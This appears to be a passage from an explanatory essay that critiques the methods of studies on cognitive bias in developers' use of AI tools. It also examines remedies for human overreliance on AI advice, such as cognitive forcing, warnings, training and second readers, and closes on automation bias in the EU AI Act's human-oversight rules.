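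The LLM study was open to the same problem, since its coders recorded whether an action was reversed alongside its bias category. If knowing the outcome influenced them, it did not produce the strong association found in the startup, which counts in their favour. But an hour of video is much harder to interpret than a short case history. Neither team measured how well independent coders agreed about biases, and both discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported kappas of 0.80 to 0.88, but for the easier job of deciding whether a developer was reading, editing, navigating, running code or thinking ahead.

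A better procedure would be to stop the recording just before each outcome, ask people who have never seen the session to label the action, and only then check whether it went wrong.

### Ninety-one reversals from one hunch

The statistical tests in both studies treat every action as independent evidence, but actions within a programming session depend on one another. One developer at the startup reversed 91 actions because he was wrongly convinced that his problem lay in the syntax of a query. The analysis counted these as 91 separate instances of fixation followed by reversal, more than a fifth of the 428 in the study. In a test on time, Chattopadhyay and colleagues even counted each of 21,407 seconds as an observation.

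The LLM study has the same weakness. Its two participants with the heaviest programming tasks averaged 112 instances of biased interaction with an LLM. If an instance means one label on one action, these two people supplied about a third of all such labels. The fixation result is fragile for the same reason. If the actions came in pairs that always received the same coding, the effective sample would be half as large and the chi-square would fall from 7.15 to about 3.6, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, even without correcting for multiple tests. The researchers could instead have compared each developer's reversal rate with and without the label, then counted how many of the 14 showed a difference.

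Neither study sets a standard for judging whether each action was an error, and many of the labelled actions look reasonable. One participant accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of a charting library partly because he already had it in mind and thought it was popular. The researchers labelled this belief confirmation. A popular library usually has better documentation and more people to ask for help, so he may have chosen well.

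The same goes for running code before reading it. Suppose trying a suggestion takes 10 seconds, it fails 30 per cent of the time, and undoing a failure takes another 30 seconds. Trying it then takes an average of 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 19 seconds, while reading it carefully might take two minutes. A developer who always tries first will reverse nearly a third of these actions and still save a lot of time, provided that failures are obvious and easy to undo. The styling code that one participant pasted in overwrote his existing code and broke the page. But calling his action an error would require showing that he should have foreseen this.

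Without a standard, the share of actions that count as biased depends heavily on how readily the coders see bias. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) used a much narrower measure, examining developers' real coding prompts for wording that might bias an AI system's reply, such as "Am I right?" after a claim. Cues for confirmation bias appeared in 30 prompts, or 0.57 per cent, and those for anchoring in 0.11 per cent. The paper treats these figures as lower bounds, and they count leading wording rather than biased actions, so they don't refute the 48.8 per cent. But two people can at least look up the wording and compare it. When the researchers reviewed 97 correctly identified cues, they had to change the type of bias for only three.

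### What the researchers say in their defence

Both teams were open about many of these limits and had reasons for their choices. Laboratory experiments give researchers control but lose the spontaneity of ordinary work, and before the startup study nobody in the field had observed developers' biases on the job. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain that they used actions, not people, as their main unit of analysis and sought transferable insights more than generalisable results. That aim is fair for a field study, but it fits badly with the *p*-values, which are meant to support conclusions beyond the recorded sessions.

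They also concede that biases can have good effects, for example by helping a developer finish in fewer steps. They looked only at reversals because, outside a controlled experiment, they could not know how many steps an unbiased developer would have taken. A commentary published with the magazine version, *Exploring Cognitive Bias 'In the Wild'*, adds that researchers still have to work out what separates heuristics that turn out well from those that don't.

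Zhou and colleagues defend reversal as a real-world indicator they could record without disturbing anyone, and describe it as a lower bound. It would be one if every reversal of a biased action were due to the bias. But developers often backtrack for other reasons, and they reversed 29 per cent of the LLM-related actions in which the researchers saw no bias.

The recordings are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring how often errors occur. In one session, ChatGPT gave a developer a wrong answer to a debugging question. When it later gave the right one, he dismissed it as "just providing the same thing again". A list of biases alone would not have suggested such a specific mistake. An experimenter could test for it by giving half of a group a wrong first answer and the other half a right one, then showing everyone the same correct answer to a second question.

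### A checklist

General criteria for taxonomies already exist. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists seven that Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen distilled from earlier work. Five match the subjective conditions of Nickerson and colleagues, and the other two are mutual exclusiveness and reliability. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), on software engineering, measures reliability by how consistently independent annotators apply a taxonomy to the same material. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) notes that researchers have historically left such judgments to experts. None of the seven criteria tests whether people really make the listed mistakes, so an auditor needs some further questions. The first four need only the published paper:

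1. Do the numbers add up at every stage of the reduction, and is there a stated rule for each removal?
2. For every headline percentage, what is the denominator, and do the abstract and the results use the same one?
3. Did the experts who validated the categories also help to create them?
4. Do the reported tests match the counts, in sample size as well as direction, and how many other tests did the researchers run?
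5. Did people working alone agree on the bias labels themselves, and not just on some easier part of the coding?
6. Could the coders see how things turned out before they decided whether a judgment was biased?
7. For each labelled case, what should the person have done instead, given what they knew at the time?
8. How much more often do labelled cases go wrong than *unlabelled* ones?
9. Does the difference hold within most of the people studied, or do a few of them supply most of the cases?
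10. Would the measure of harm detect a mistake that the person never noticed, and would it ignore ordinary trial and error?
11. On the same data, does the taxonomy predict anything that a shorter, older one does not?

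## Using a catalogue to prevent errors

Each part of a catalogue entry helps in designing a remedy. The trigger shows what to change, and the predicted judgment shows what to measure afterwards. The rival explanation matters because a remedy aimed at the wrong cause will probably fail. Suppose a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation without reading the patient's notes. If the cause is automation bias, hiding the recommendation until the clinician has opened the notes might help. If the cause is lack of time, this won't help, because the clinician will open the notes and close them without reading them.

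| Remedy for this entry | What the hospital would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Run a course on automation bias | Clinicians know the bias but do not notice it in their own decisions |
| Warning | Print a reminder to check the notes beside each recommendation | Clinicians ignore the reminder, or start to doubt right recommendations |
| Own answer first | Hide the recommendation until the clinician enters a diagnosis | Clinicians enter a careless guess, or cling to it afterwards |
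| Second reader | Have a colleague confirm each decision | The colleague accepts the same wrong recommendation |

The hospital can then compare clinicians who have the remedy with others who do not. The comparison needs to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a remedy that made clinicians reject every recommendation would look like a complete success.

### Making people think first

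Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgments, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this approach to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

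Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note of the system's confidence when it was low. The forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. These are the results for picking out the ingredient:

| Group | Right when the suggestion was wrong (%) | Followed the wrong suggestion (%) | Right overall (%) |
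|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49 | Not applicable | 42 |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8 | 64 | 56 |
| Forcing | 27 | 48 | 57 |

Forcing reduced overreliance, raising accuracy from 8 to 27 per cent on the quarter of pictures where the AI's suggestion was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those pictures. That improvement alone would have added nearly five points to overall accuracy, which rose by only one. So in every 100 pictures, people seem to have gained about five right answers where the suggestion was wrong and lost about four where it was right. If those rates stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the system was right more than about four times in five. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

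Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 recommendations would add 50 minutes to a clinician's work. The effect on satisfaction was smaller than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the designs that reduced overreliance most received the least favourable ratings. On five-point scales, however, average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and average willingness to use the system was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it. Neither difference was significant, though people did find the forcing designs more complex.

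Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped those who don't, when participants had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. When participants only had to pick out the ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts.

Later experiments have tested cognitive forcing on longer texts. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about its policies. Each question came with a company document and an AI-written answer, and half the AI answers had no basis in the document. On half the tasks, depending on their group, participants had to write their own answer first, read the document first, or work with relevant passages highlighted.

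Forcing did not significantly reduce the damage from the false answers, but participants rarely over-relied on the AI. They used false AI answers in 13 per cent of cases, or about 18 responses in the whole study, compared with 92 per cent for sound ones. Eighteen responses are too few to show whether any of the three designs works.

The study is more useful for the side effects it found. Some people kept their own correct answer and added the AI's false one to it. One participant wrote that an employee should use the corporate credit card for a private hotel booking, and also that they should use a personal card. Ashktorab and colleagues see this as a possible drawback of making people write their own answer first. Such responses don't fit into a count of accepted and rejected answers.

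In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

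According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, without adding mental effort. But the group that got these questions had significantly lower overreliance only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that got no questions. Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the group that got them had the highest overreliance.

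Two details make the result harder to interpret. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, but 60 people finished without questions and only 45 finished with the questions about assumptions. Those 45 may have been more careful to begin with. The paper's adjusted analysis also reverses the raw accuracy ranking of all four groups, moving the assumptions group from highest to lowest, so Ghosh and colleagues may have modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. If they did, the adjusted analysis supports using the questions about assumptions, and if they didn't, it counts against using them.

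### When a warning does more harm than good

A warning takes less effort than forcing but is easier to ignore. According to research reviewed in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a warning can affect people's decisions only if they notice it, understand it and consider it relevant. When the same disclaimer appears under every answer, whatever the topic or risk, people come to treat it as background text.

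*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three remedies for overreliance in a randomised experiment with 400 people: adding a disclaimer, highlighting the uncertain parts of the advice, and only implying the answer. Participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The remedies reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

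Telling people how confident the system is may not help either. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a note when the system's confidence was low did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

The earlier reliance table shows how a warning can succeed by one measure and fail overall. The user sees 100 outputs, 80 of which are right. When the user rejects an output and works out their own answer, that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose a general warning makes the user reject half of the outputs they would have accepted. A targeted warning, by contrast, appears only beside outputs with a visible sign of trouble, such as an impossible date.

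| | No warning | General warning | Targeted warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 38 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 52.5% | 10% |
| Final answers right (of 100) | 82 | 71 | 84.6 |

Both warnings halve overreliance, but the general one leaves the user with 11 fewer right answers. Each wrong output the user newly rejects adds 0.6 right answers on average, and each right output newly rejected removes 0.4. Rejecting seven more wrong outputs therefore gains 4.2 right answers, so a warning does more harm than good if it also makes the user reject over 10.5 more right outputs. If a user working alone is right with probability *h*, rejecting one wrong output offsets rejecting *h* ÷ (1 − *h*) right ones, which is 1.5 here.

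This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If accepting a machine's error did *k* times as much harm as making one's own, total harm would be 14*k* + 4 without a warning and 7*k* + 22 with the general one. The general warning would reduce total harm if *k* were more than about 2.6. A value that high is plausible for an invented witness in a murder appeal, but not for a film recommendation.

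A general warning is harder to justify for a more accurate model, because more of the outputs the warning leads people to reject will be right. A company that writes a disclaimer for one model should test it again on the next.

### Teaching people the biases

Courses on bias aim to improve later decisions, whereas cognitive forcing acts on the decision at hand. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which forcing improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about common pitfalls. Those studies concern diagnosis in general, so they don't establish how a course on automation bias would affect people who use AI.

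Teaching people facts about a system can make them rely on it more or trust it less. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which information about a system's accuracy increased reliance on it. However, *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (de Brito Duarte and Campos) cites an experiment in which such information reduced trust. Both results make sense if the first group had underestimated the system's accuracy and the second had overestimated it. A trainer therefore needs to know what people already believe about a system before deciding what to tell them.

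There is better evidence for narrower lessons. The chatbots in Xuan and colleagues' experiment taught people to recognise what an explanation could not show, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had a reward and feedback. Neither experiment taught people the name of a bias. Practising on a particular mistake and then seeing the right answer looks more promising than a lecture on the whole catalogue. But Shaw and Nave's participants received feedback throughout, so their result doesn't show whether the improvement would last without it.

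### Adding a second reader

A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose two people with the habits in the "no warning" column check each output separately, and an output passes only if both accept it. If their decisions are independent, they will pass 49 per cent of the wrong outputs (0.7 × 0.7), down from 70 per cent for one reader. They will also block nearly 10 per cent of the correct outputs (1 − 0.95²), up from 5 per cent, and use twice the staff time.

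Two readers' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. If half the errors are obvious and accepted by 40 per cent of readers, and the other half are subtle and accepted by everyone, one reader passes 70 per cent of errors on average. Two independent readers would both pass 49 per cent (0.7²), but these two both pass 58 per cent ((0.4² + 1) ÷ 2). The second reader therefore catches an extra 12 per cent of all errors rather than 21 per cent.

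Readers who talk to each other may do even worse. de Brito Duarte and Campos warn that groupthink, the tendency to conform to the majority, may increase overreliance when groups use AI. They cite research by Chiang and colleagues that compared how groups and individuals used AI to judge whether offenders would reoffend. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the second reader decide before seeing the first reader's verdict or the machine's. To find out whether a second reader is worthwhile, it could randomly assign cases to one reader or two and count the errors caught and the correct recommendations blocked.

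Other workplace rules can discourage the checking they are meant to ensure. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they flagged. A rule that makes reviewers justify every override in writing, but not acceptances, might have the same effect.

### Whether one remedy causes another error

de Brito Duarte and Campos argue that a remedy for one bias can set off another. People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may anchor on their own answer instead. If the suggestion happens to agree with them, they may accept it with less thought than before, which is confirmation bias. The argument draws on earlier research, but the paper itself reports no new experiment.

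The apparent loss of right answers in the meal experiment fits this argument, since people who had to think first made less use of good suggestions. But if commitment to their own answers were the cause, people who answered first should have done worse than those who only waited. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the forcing designs on any measure, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

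In the results for writing plans, by contrast, under-reliance was highest among people who had no forcing questions, although the differences between groups were not significant. The study by Chanda and colleagues can't resolve the question, because all the dermatologists in it answered first. So there is some evidence that forcing makes people miss good advice, but much less that a second bias is the reason.

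A remedy may also affect how people handle tasks where it isn't used. In the study of company policies, people in the write-first group used the AI's answer in 61 per cent of the tasks that did not require them to write first, compared with 42 per cent in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people were making up for the extra effort elsewhere. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), so this possibility still needs testing.

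They recommend using forcing only when the AI system is not very confident. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions a similar proposal for "selective frictions", along with research suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias and that physicians tire of alerts. Selective forcing should save time and apply to fewer correct outputs, but it depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. It would miss confident errors, which may be the ones people most need help with.

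Designers can also use a bias instead of countering it. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, cite research by Danry and colleagues that used framing to help people spot flawed reasoning. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues caution that using or countering a bias may take some control away from users, because people are often unaware of the biases involved.

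### Automation bias in EU law

The EU's AI Act names automation bias, in the broad sense of the term, in its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article does not name the opposite tendency, to reject correct output.

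Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

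The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. The Act had required providers and users of AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and they now have to take measures to help staff become so. The change was partly a response to complaints about the burden on smaller companies.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Separate verification guards against groupthink, but the same convincing match may still mislead both people. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

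There is only weak evidence that awareness alone makes people better at catching errors. Skitka's students made errors despite a warning that the automated aid could be wrong. Errors were also made by the pilots, who knew that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and by the physicians in Pakistan, whose training covered how to evaluate AI output. These results show that awareness is not enough to prevent errors, but not whether it reduces them, because none of the studies compared these people with others who had no warning or training.

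Awareness may work better when checking is easy. Ashktorab and colleagues told participants that the AI might be inaccurate and that they should verify its answers against the document, which was on the same screen. Participants rarely used the false answers. Again, there was no comparison group without the instruction, so having the document on screen may explain the result. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* did compare people with and without a disclaimer, and its results suggest that a reminder can change how much people rely on a system without making them better at choosing when to rely on it.

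*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle requirements like these. An inspector could confirm that overseers had taken a course or could define automation bias, but the pilots would probably have passed such a test. A more demanding test would mix planted errors with correct outputs in the overseers' ordinary work and set in advance how many of each they may misjudge.
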